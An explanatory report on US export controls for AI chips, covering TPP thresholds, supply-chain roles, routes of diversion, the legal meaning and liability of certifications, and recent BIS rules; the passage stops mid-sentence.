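# Annual certification and reporting duties for sellers of AI chips: security plans, verification and the record on diversion

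## AI chips, export controls and how chips are diverted

AI chips are processors that do the very large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies design most of the leading ones, and the United States government restricts where they may go. Permission to sell abroad increasingly depends on certifications, which are signed statements that carry legal liability if they are false. The seller, or the company that will own the chips, may have to certify, for instance, that the buyer is genuine or that the data centre can keep out thieves and hackers. As of early December 2026, no American rule requires every seller of AI chips to file a certification each year. Current duties come with particular licences and exemptions, and bills in Congress would add an annual audit or attestation.

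Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from the processors in gaming computers. The data-centre versions combine very large-scale parallel processing with fast memory and circuits specialised for AI, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The legal category also includes tensor processing units, programmable logic chips and other designs if they are fast enough.

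The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, citing national security. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, gives the fullest recent statement of the reasons. BIS argues there that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. The controls mainly target countries in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

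The effectiveness of the controls is disputed. CSIS judges that they can delay China's AI developers but not decisively stop them. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models on a mix of hardware, some of it smuggled. But the example could also support the controls, since DeepSeek may have done worse without the smuggled chips.

### How American law follows a chip

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. An exporter must first establish whether an item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the phrase to cover everything inside the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, and certain foreign goods that are the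 "direct product" of American technology or software. The last category is especially important for AI chips because foundries in Taiwan make most of them. A chip that a Californian company designs and a Taiwanese foundry makes can fall under American law at its first sale and every later one, even if it never enters the United States.

Whether the owner needs a licence is a separate question that depends on the chip's performance, destination, user and use. Under the EAR, three kinds of event can trigger the requirement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A firm in Malaysia that sells its servers to another firm there has made a transfer even if the machines stay in the same rack. Stopovers do not change the legal destination.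 If a seller in Texas ships to Singapore knowing that the goods will continue to China, the law treats the shipment as an export to China.

An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, usually with conditions. Officials review the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. A licence exemption, or "license exception" in the American rules, is a standing permission for anyone who meets its terms. BIS's *License exceptions* describes it as an authorisation to export or reexport items that would otherwise need a licence. Some exemptions require the exporter to notify BIS before shipment. Others leave the exporter to decide whether its transaction qualifies, so no official examines the buyer beforehand and the government relies much more on what the exporter says about itself and its customer.

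### Total processing performance

The rules need a number to separate an AI chip from an ordinary one. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), the basic step in multiplying matrices and therefore in running a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest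 result counts.

Take Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones in the calculation gives about the same result, because the chip does roughly twice as many operations on them. BIS counts only operations on dense matrices, so exporters may not use the larger figure that brochures often print for sparse matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an earlier exemption under which one company could receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, which agrees with the result here.

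A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the top category if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic dies in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining more small, efficient chips.

TPP now serves as a general measure of computing power. BIS's November 2026 restrictions on remote computing apply above an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s. But TPP leaves out memory speed, which can limit a chip's usefulness as much as arithmetic speed does. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened case-by-case review for some sales to China in return for a set of certifications, therefore requires a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

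### From the designer to the second-hand market

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but own no factories to make them, so they send their designs to a foundry. This is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS. The designer knows exactly what the finished chip will do. The foundry has the physical chip and can estimate the number of transistors on it, but may know much less about who is behind the order. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, the diversion began before there were finished chips to smuggle.

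In response, BIS's 2025 rule requires a foundry or packaging company to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved or authorised designer can rebut the presumption by attesting to the chip's performance. The foundry or an approved packager can rebut it by attesting that the transistor count is low enough (the basic limit is 30 billion). An end user's assurance is not sufficient. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers in certain countries.

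After packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, the chip typically goes to a server maker. An H100 usually shares a server with seven others. The server maker can record which serial numbers went into which machine and where it sent the machine. The designer knows it sold a batch to this server maker. On a large project, the designer will often know the final customer as well, but on a small order it may have only a name that someone passed up the supply chain.

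Distributors come next, unless the server maker sells directly. A distributor may hold the server for a few weeks and then sell it to a data-centre company or another reseller. The distributor deals with the buyer in person, sees the payment and arranges the delivery, but normally does not know what happens to the server afterwards. Each further reseller adds another set of records that the designer cannot see.

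In a data centre, the operator's staff know most about a chip because they can walk up to the rack. But they may know where the chip is without knowing who is using it, since one company can own the servers, a second can run the building, and a third can rent the computing time and sublet it to a fourth. Outsiders have trouble establishing even the chip's location. CSIS notes that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal is not necessarily missing.

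A few years later the owner replaces its machines and sells the old ones. The EAR still apply, treating a sale within the country as a transfer and a sale abroad as a reexport. But the new seller may never have dealt with BIS, and nobody tells the designer about the sale unless a contract or licence condition requires it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, concluded that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to know who possessed AI chips after export. Some companies along the chain did know who held the chips at their own stage, but no one was gathering that information in one place.

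### Routes of diversion

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. According to CNAS, it typically begins with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, after which the chips pass through a complicated series of further transactions.

The buyer may be a sham. Exporters check customers against the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions, but a new company won't be on it. CNAS estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up online, while investigators can need years to expose it. In one reported case involving 2,400 chips, the smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered from a reseller and installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them on to China. On the day of delivery, a reseller could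 have truthfully certified that the chips were in a working data centre in Malaysia. Limits per customer have the same weakness. Burga expected the 1,700-chip allowance to become the weakest part of the controls because anyone who needs more chips can register more companies.

A legitimate distributor or data-centre company in a country with lighter restrictions can buy more chips than it needs and resell the surplus. Burga's figures imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100, so even a small shipment is valuable. CSIS names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong as hubs of this trade. In November 2026, BIS extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. It excluded American-headquartered buyers if the exporter reports the sales. Country-wide licensing also applies to honest buyers, and Burga argues that it encourages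 them to look for suppliers outside the United States.

A Chinese company can buy chips through a subsidiary in a third country while giving the seller an accurate name and delivery address. The American rules therefore apply according to where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and a subsidiary abroad needs the same permission as its parent would. Ownership can be difficult to trace, however, because a holding company can stand between parent and subsidiary, a nominee can hold the shares, and the seller's file will contain only what the buyer chose to disclose.

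With remote rental, a customer in China pays for time on chips in another country and sends its programs over the internet, so no chips are shipped to China. An inspector would find every chip in its rack, and a location-reporting device would show that none had moved. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Distinguishing between them requires records of who the customers are and how they use the chips.

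The legal status of such rentals was unclear for years. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop the use of remote computing in third countries to get around the controls on physical shipments. A licence is now required when a party to the transaction has "knowledge" that the chips will provide more than the threshold amount of computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable. It also points out that the duty covers later changes of use, whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale. A seller's statement about a data centre may therefore be accurate when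 made, even if the data centre takes on its first large Chinese customer a year later.

### Three companies behind the word "vendor"

The vendor in a sale of AI chips can be a chip designer, a server maker or a distributor, and some of these are much better placed than others to certify security. Proposals to require certification from "chip vendors" tend to treat them all as one kind of company.

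The designer can vouch for the chip's performance, and it controls the firmware, the built-in software that might one day report a chip's location or block it from running. It can also set terms for its direct customers, but if it sells through others, it knows about the final user only second-hand. A server maker knows the machine's configuration and first delivery address, and it may hear of the machine again if the owner asks for a repair. The distributor knows the buyer best but has the least control over the hardware, and it may be a small firm whose profit depends on a sale it should question.

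The company with the most control over the chip therefore often knows the least about the buyer. None of the three runs the data centre, unless the same company does both, so a vendor that certifies the locks on the doors or the screening of cloud customers is largely repeating what the operator has said. A law could require the operator to sign instead, or make the vendor obtain evidence from it. If the law requires only a signature from "the vendor", it remains unclear whether the person signing could have known that the certification was accurate.

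Any rule that makes exports depend on certificates raises three questions: what the company certifies, who checks it, and whether the rule reduces the number of chips that end up where the law forbids them to go.

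## What it means to certify, and how it differs from reporting, planning and auditing

A mistake can have quite different legal consequences depending on whether it appears in a certificate, a report, a security plan or an audit.

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells a hundred servers to a data-centre company in Malaysia. Before shipping, it signs a certificate stating that the buyer has no Chinese parent company. Every six months it sends BIS a report listing the servers it has shipped. If it later learns that a Chinese company has bought its customer, it sends BIS an event-triggered notice. The Malaysian company writes a security plan setting out how it will guard the building and screen the people who rent its computing time. Later, someone from the company or an outside assessor signs an attestation that these measures meet the government's requirements. The attestation is worth much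 more if it comes from the outside assessor. In an audit, someone who had no part in the work checks the records or counts the servers, and writes down the findings.

| Document | What it asserts | Who signs | Period | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Stated facts are true, or the signer intends to do something | The company that owes the duty | One sale, or the position on a given date | It is a false statement. If the facts change later, the signer must tell BIS |
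| Report | What the company did, such as its shipments and customers | The exporter or licence holder | A past period, such as six months | It is a false statement. A missing report is a separate violation |
| Event-triggered notice | Something has happened or changed | Whoever made the earlier statement or owes the duty | The event | A false notice is a false statement, and silence is a violation |
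| Security plan | How a company will protect the chips | Usually the operator | The future | Often nothing, unless a rule, licence or certificate commits the company to the plan |
| Attestation | The facts meet a list of requirements | The company or an outside assessor | A date, or the period assessed | The signer has made a false statement, and the company may also have broken the requirement |
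| Audit | The auditor's findings | The auditor | A past period, for the records or sites examined | A false finding is a false statement, but an honest one can miss what lay outside the sample |

These are working definitions. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, has no entry for "certification", "attestation" or "audit". Calling a certificate a description would make little difference to a company's liability, because BIS's *Part 764*, which lists violations and sanctions, forbids any "false or misleading representation, statement, or certification".

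Whether a certification is false can depend on its exact wording. If a data centre has no guards, a seller who certifies that it has guards at every door has made a false statement, but a seller who certifies only that the operator said so may have made a true one. Under the January 2026 rule on selling H200 chips to China, BIS asks the applicant to certify or confirm some facts, but only to describe the buyer's physical security.

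On BIS's standard form for a foreign buyer's statement, the purchaser and the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the goods) sign to take responsibility for the form's contents. According to BIS's instructions, the exporter certifies that nobody altered the form afterwards. Such certifications carry regulatory force because BIS's *Part 748* incorporates the ones on its application forms into the EAR.

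A shipping clerk could certify many sales in a day without thinking of it as certification. When exporters file shipment data electronically, they enter a code for the licence or exemption they are using. BIS explains that an exporter who enters the code for an exemption certifies that the sale meets its conditions. Entering the code for "no licence required" also counts as a certification.

### Certificates for one sale and certificates for a year

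A seller usually signs a certificate for a single sale before the chips leave, when BIS can still stop them. The certificate covers a particular buyer, place and quantity, so an investigator can check it later, but it does not cover later resales or rentals. Sale-by-sale certificates also hide patterns across sales. If one smuggler owns ten new companies that each order fifty chips, the seller may sign ten certificates that each look unremarkable.

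An annual certificate can help with both problems, because the seller has to think about old customers again and can look at the year's orders together. It might notice that five of the ten companies share an address. But if the certificate is due on December 31 and a customer resells its chips on February 1, eleven months pass before anyone has to sign anything about them. If resales were spread evenly through the year, the average delay would be six months. Annual certificates may also be too general to check. A statement such as "We complied with the export rules this year" doesn't identify any server to check, as a list of serial numbers and confirmed locations would.

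American law already partly addresses certificates that go out of date. Under BIS's rules, a certification remains in effect after the company files it. The signer must notify BIS in writing, immediately, on receiving information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact or intention has changed or may change. This test is objective, so a company can't excuse itself by saying its staff missed the significance of an email. The regulation applies to "every person" who has made a statement. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, contains a similar duty but limits it to statements made to the Commerce Department about a licence or other authorisation.

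But the duty starts only when the seller receives information. A seller that never speaks to its customer after delivery will usually have nothing to report to BIS. An annual certificate that the seller has heard of no diversion would therefore add fairly little to existing law beyond a deadline and a signature. It would add much more if the seller first had to ask each customer where the chips were and obtain evidence.

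### False statements and the meaning of "knowledge"

The EAR's ban on false statements covers licence applications, as well as statements made in an investigation, in a required report, in connection with an export, or in any "export control document". BIS defines that term to include supporting papers, electronic shipment filings and bills of lading. The ban applies to statements made to officials directly or "indirectly through any other person", so a buyer that lies to a seller can break the rule if the seller passes the lie on to officials.

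The ban does not mention what the speaker knew, which leaves open whether a company breaks it by signing something it honestly believes. The closest guidance from a court is *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a neighbouring rule against causing, aiding or abetting a violation. BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to recipients on the Entity List in France and Pakistan. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name matched the list exactly, even if the address was the same. FedEx settled for $500,000 and agreed to external audits of its compliance programme. It then sued, arguing that a company cannot aid a violation it does not know about.

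The court rejected the argument. Congress had required willfulness for crimes, and knowledge or intent for some other violations, but had put no such words in the civil rule on aiding. Congress had also let the Commerce Department consider culpability when setting the penalty. The department could therefore apply strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind.

The FedEx decision is a limited guide to certificates. Congress has restricted judicial review of export controls, so the court asked only whether the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its powers, and the case concerned aiding violations rather than false statements. But the ban on false statements also doesn't specify a state of mind, and the court quoted a 2009 department decision that treated most violations in the same section as strict liability offences. A company that signs an innocent falsehood is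 probably exposed to a civil penalty, even if BIS would rarely seek one.

Other violations do require knowledge, including selling, moving or servicing a chip with knowledge that someone has exported it illegally. As in the remote-computing rule, it is enough to be aware of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS's definition lets officials infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them, but it does not list mere carelessness as a basis for that inference.

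Suppose a distributor receives an order for 800 chips from a company with little business history. The company gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final destination and declines the usual installation. All three facts are on BIS's published list of "red flags" for possible diversion. The distributor does not know for certain that the chips are going to China, but it has a duty to inquire, and if it ships without a good explanation, it risks a finding that it had "knowledge". BIS calls telling sales staff not to ask about the final user "self-blinding" and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. BIS also warns that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so if a salesman in Singapore knows that a certificate is false, the company may be treated as knowing it too, even if an executive in California sincerely believes the certificate.

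Enforcement increasingly relies on the broader part of this definition. In July 2025 the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of chip-design software over exports to China. Carlson (2025) writes in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* that the BIS settlement was based not just on what the company actually knew but also on what it had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability. Carlson regards this as an escalation.

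To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors must prove that the violation was willful. They can also use the general law against lying to the federal government, the U.S. Code's *§ 1001. Statements or entries generally*, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction. Trivial errors are not material, and an honest mistake is not a crime under either law.

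### Fines, prison and denial orders

The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 as of August 2026, according to *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations. The amount has not risen since January 2025 because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

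The fixed amount seldom matters for AI chips. At about $25,000 per H100, the price that Burga's figures imply, the eight chips in one server cost $200,000, and twice that is more than $374,474. For the hundred servers in the Malaysian example, the chips alone would bring the maximum to $40 million if BIS treated the sale as one transaction.

This formula is hard to apply to an annual certificate. Suppose a server maker falsely certifies in December that all its customers still have their chips. BIS could argue that the year's sales are the "transaction" behind the violation. The company could reply that an annual certificate isn't tied to any transaction, which would limit the penalty for the false certificate to $374,474. The statute's wording doesn't settle which reading is correct. BIS could still bring separate charges over any illegal exports the certificate concealed, but it would have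 to prove who was responsible for them.

Each willful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum prison term under the general false-statement law is usually five years.

BIS can also take away a company's export privileges. A denial order typically bars the company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and BIS's *Penalties* warns that it is unlawful for anyone else to join the company in such an export transaction. A full order would end the foreign sales of an American chip designer, whose products are all subject to the EAR, but BIS can write a narrower one.

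Before imposing a civil penalty, including a ban on exporting, BIS must give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing. But to prevent an imminent or continuing violation, it can issue a temporary denial order without hearing from the company first. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it, for up to a year if there is a pattern of violations. BIS can also deny export privileges for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. A conviction under the general false-statement law is enough, so a lie on a certificate can lead to a long ban even if prosecutors never prove an illegal export.

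Actual penalties vary greatly within these limits. BIS acknowledges in its guidelines, which the D.C. Circuit quotes, that many violations are isolated, made in good faith or merely careless, and that a warning letter or no action may be enough. A company can reduce its penalty by disclosing a violation before the government finds out. It sends an initial notification and then has 180 days to provide a full account. If a company discovers a significant violation and deliberately does not disclose it, BIS counts this against the company.

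### True in January, resold in June

Suppose the Texas server maker certifies in January that its Malaysian customer will use the servers in its own data centre. The customer means to do so, but in June it runs short of money and sells them to a broker in Shenzhen without a licence.

The customer is liable for the illegal reexport. If it signed its own statement about how it would use the servers, it also had to tell BIS when its intention changed. The broker is also liable if it bought the servers knowing that the sale was illegal.

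The server maker made no false statement in January, and if it hears nothing about the resale, it has no change to report. BIS could try to argue that the company "caused" the violation by supplying the servers, since causing does not require knowledge, but this would require a very broad reading of the word. FedEx itself carried the packages at issue, whereas the server maker completed a lawful sale months earlier. The server maker would be in a worse position if it had promised that the servers would never leave Malaysia, especially if BIS had made that promise a condition of the licence.

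Suppose that in July an engineer in Shenzhen asks the server maker for technical help and quotes one of the serial numbers. A reasonably prudent person would suspect a resale, so the company must notify BIS immediately. It must also look into the request, and if it repairs the server knowing that it was exported illegally, it commits a separate violation.

The server maker has a duty to notify because it certified the end use in January. The EAR do not generally require people to report other people's violations. Under BIS's rules, someone who learns of a violation "may" notify the enforcement office. A company that had made no relevant statement could refuse the repair and say nothing.

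### A customer's lie, passed on in good faith

This time the Malaysian company is a front. It tells the server maker that it has no Chinese parent, but a company in Shenzhen owns it through nominees. The server maker checks the available records, finds nothing odd and repeats the statement in its licence application.

The Malaysian company has made a false statement to BIS through another person. It did so deliberately, so it has also committed a crime, though American prosecutors may struggle to reach anyone responsible.

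BIS's guidance allows exporters to rely on a customer's statements and repeat them in their filings unless red flags oblige them to verify. But BIS also warns that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR, and the ban on false statements has no exception for good faith. The server maker is therefore safe from criminal liability but could in theory face a civil penalty, though a warning letter or no action at all is much more likely. It could reduce this risk by writing "the customer states that it has no Chinese parent", so that BIS would know the claim was the customer's and not the seller's own finding.

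The protection disappears once there are red flags, which sellers of AI chips may find hard to avoid. One flag on BIS's list is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS says this applies particularly to goods for which an exporter would typically have that information, such as advanced computing items. BIS could therefore treat even honest ignorance of the final user as a reason for a chip designer to investigate before shipping.

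### A plan that nobody carries out

In the last case, the Malaysian company writes an excellent security plan. It promises cameras in every aisle, two-person access to the server rooms and a weekly count of serial numbers, but nobody buys the cameras or does the counts.

If the plan was voluntary and nobody sent it to BIS, the company has probably broken no export rule by ignoring it. If BIS made the plan a condition of a licence, whoever the condition binds commits a violation with each measure they neglect, even if no chip goes missing, because the EAR forbid omitting an action that a licence requires. The condition may bind the exporter, the operator or both, so a seller should read it carefully before accepting responsibility for cameras in someone else's building.

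If someone signed a certificate as well, liability depends on its wording. "We have installed the cameras" is false. "We have a security plan" is literally true, but BIS could call it misleading if the signer knew that nobody was following the plan. "We will install the cameras" states an intention, so it was false from the start if the company never meant to install them. If the company did mean to and later gave up, it had to notify BIS of the change.

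The server maker that forwarded the plan is in much the same position as one that passes on a customer's lie. It is reasonably safe if it presented the plan as the operator's and had no reason to doubt it. It is in much more danger if it certified that the measures were in place, or if its engineers visited the site, saw that there were no cameras and said nothing.

The operator's intent would be the hardest thing to prove. A plan reads the same whether the operator later abandoned it or never meant to follow it, so investigators would need budgets, purchase orders or internal emails to tell which happened.

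## What chip sellers must certify and report now

Recent BIS rules set most of the current US certification and reporting requirements for AI chips. They cover sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, shipments to countries with a high risk of diversion, the rental of computing power to Chinese companies, and the manufacture of chips for other firms.

### Nine certifications for selling H200s to China

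BIS used to presume it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. Since January 15, 2026, it has reviewed applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies easily. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, but has faster memory. AMD's MI325X, at roughly 20,900 TPP, barely qualifies.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to ship H200s to China directly from Taiwan, so chips made there have to pass through the United States first. It also presumes refusal if a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre abroad.

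An applicant must certify that its application meets nine requirements, which BIS numbers (i) to (ix). It can file the certification with the application or commit to filing it before the chips ship. If it does neither, the old presumption of denial applies.

Requirements (i) to (iii) mostly serve trade policy. Under (i), the applicant must tell BIS how many units of the chip have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also list the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power use and interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other components), and explain any changes to these specifications since launch.

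Under (ii), the applicant certifies that American customers won't wait longer because of the Chinese sales. This covers future orders and all of the applicant's advanced chips, including models it isn't selling to China. The applicant also certifies that the exports won't take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. It must supply supporting data, but the capacity claim is hard to prove when a foundry is full, since a production line making H200s for China could probably be making something else.

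Requirement (iii) caps the total TPP exported to China and Macau at 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Americans have received 1,000,000 H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau. BIS's explanation of the rule states the cap in units and the binding text states it in TPP, but the two are equivalent if every unit has the same TPP. The American total runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so the cap rises only while Americans keep buying the model.

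BIS also gives a security reason for these three requirements, that China's computing capacity should not exceed America's. But the requirements don't restrict who uses the chips in China, so a seller could meet all three and the whole shipment could still go to a military laboratory.

Requirements (iv) to (viii) deal with that problem. Under (iv), the applicant confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List or under certain weapons-related sanctions. The applicant also confirms that none of these forbidden users will get remote access to the chips, which is demanding because it covers the buyer's customers as well as the buyer.

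The next requirement concerns know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the computing time. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the applicant must certify that the company receiving the chips "will employ rigorous" KYC procedures. The binding text of (v) is weaker, requiring only that the applicant obtain a description of the procedures from that company and send it to BIS. If the company never carries out the checks it describes, the applicant has still complied with (v), though the applicant's confirmation under (iv) may turn out to be wrong.

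Under (vi), the applicant gives BIS a list of the intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent company is located, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a cloud company in China, this would be nearly its whole customer list. The applicant has to get the names from the buyer or someone else who knows them. The list also goes out of date quickly, since a cloud company may sign up new customers every day.

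Requirement (vii) applies if the buyer or end user rents out computing time. The applicant must verify, through the buyer if necessary, that the cloud company or its customers comply with (iv). It must also verify that they won't transfer the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of AI models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a forbidden user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the condition on weights would bar a cloud customer from publishing a model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek has done. An exporter in California has little chance of preventing publication, and nobody can recall the files once they are public.

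For physical security, (viii) requires only a description, with no minimum number of guards or cameras. None of the nine requirements covers how the buyer will keep hackers out. BIS wrote a much more detailed security code for data centres in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, but never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Under (ix), the applicant confirms that an independent laboratory will test every shipment before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It can't be under Chinese control or have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and it may earn nothing from the export except its fee. It can test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. The exporter then sends BIS the laboratory's certificate that the specifications in the application are accurate.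 BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter that was using it loses case-by-case review until it names another.

Testing guards against a seller that gets a licence for H200s and ships something faster. It is the only one of the nine requirements that makes someone other than the applicant and its customer examine the facts before export. But the tests cover only the chip, which its designer already knows well, and not where the buyer will send it.

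Few companies could complete the whole certification from their own records. It covers foundry capacity, which the designer knows about, and the Chinese data centre, which a distributor may know more about.

BIS's paperwork estimate seems to leave out the time needed to gather this information. BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year to add 28.3 hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes each, which may be enough to fill in a form but is hardly enough to investigate a cloud company's customers.

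BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certification by any method it considers appropriate, but it does not say how often or which elements. The nine requirements do not include a report after delivery. Unless the licence requires one, the applicant's only later reporting duty is the general duty to tell BIS about material changes the applicant learns of.

### Licences and reports for five more countries

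BIS issued the rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, and says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it while BIS collects comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

The rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) where BIS used to write "artificial intelligence" (AI), following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip, and the term does not imply that a system is smarter than people.

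The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil covers shipments to those countries and transfers between companies within them. BIS will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

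The exemption for recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States applies only if the seller meets "certain reporting requirements". According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must do the reporting. If a distributor in Singapore sells servers to the local branch of an American cloud company, the distributor is the transferor and must report the sale, and the chip designer may never learn of it.

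BIS's summary of the rule does not give the contents of these reports or a schedule for them, and their value against diversion depends heavily on both. An inspector could check a report that listed the recipient's name, the address and the serial numbers, but not one that listed only quantities. The schedule matters because a smuggler can empty a data centre in a few days.

No official approves the recipient in advance, so the exporter has to judge whether the recipient counts as American. Someone trying to avoid the licence might set up a company with a small office in Texas to buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia. If the reports name recipients, BIS would at least have a company to investigate, but it would still rely on the exporter, or later its own staff, to notice that the Texas office was a front.

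The Texas server maker has to find out who owns its Malaysian customer before it knows which duty it has. If the customer has an American parent, the server maker can ship without a country licence but must report. If the customer is Malaysian-owned, the server maker must apply for a licence. If the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese, the server maker also needs a licence, but BIS presumes that it will refuse. The rule requires exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to check for direct and indirect ownership or control by people in China and the other D:5 countries.

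Even the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad was unclear until recently. BIS introduced it in November 2023 and later moved it into a provision that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so sellers had to work out whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated that the requirement had remained in effect, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Data centres that might have received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice. A seller that had misread the law in the meantime could have entered the code for "no licence required" in good faith and made a false certification.

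Malaysia has asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. Malaysia has had a permit system since July 2025, but according to EconoTimes it covers American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, and smugglers who don't apply for a permit won't appear in the records.

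American exporters send their applications and reports to BIS, but only Malaysian officials have the authority to enter a building in Malaysia. BIS has also warned that countries which "tolerate evasion" of the November rule may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Malaysia could therefore face these restrictions for failing to stop companies whose names only the US government has.

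### Data centres with Chinese customers

The November rule also restricts remote rental. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing power was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley Rein reads the November rule as narrowing this position considerably without entirely abandoning it.

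The rule works by regulating the chips that provide the computing power. It applies to shipments to any country if the seller knows that the data centre will supply Chinese companies above the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. "Chinese" here is shorthand for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in any D:5 country or Macau. For H200s, the calculation is:

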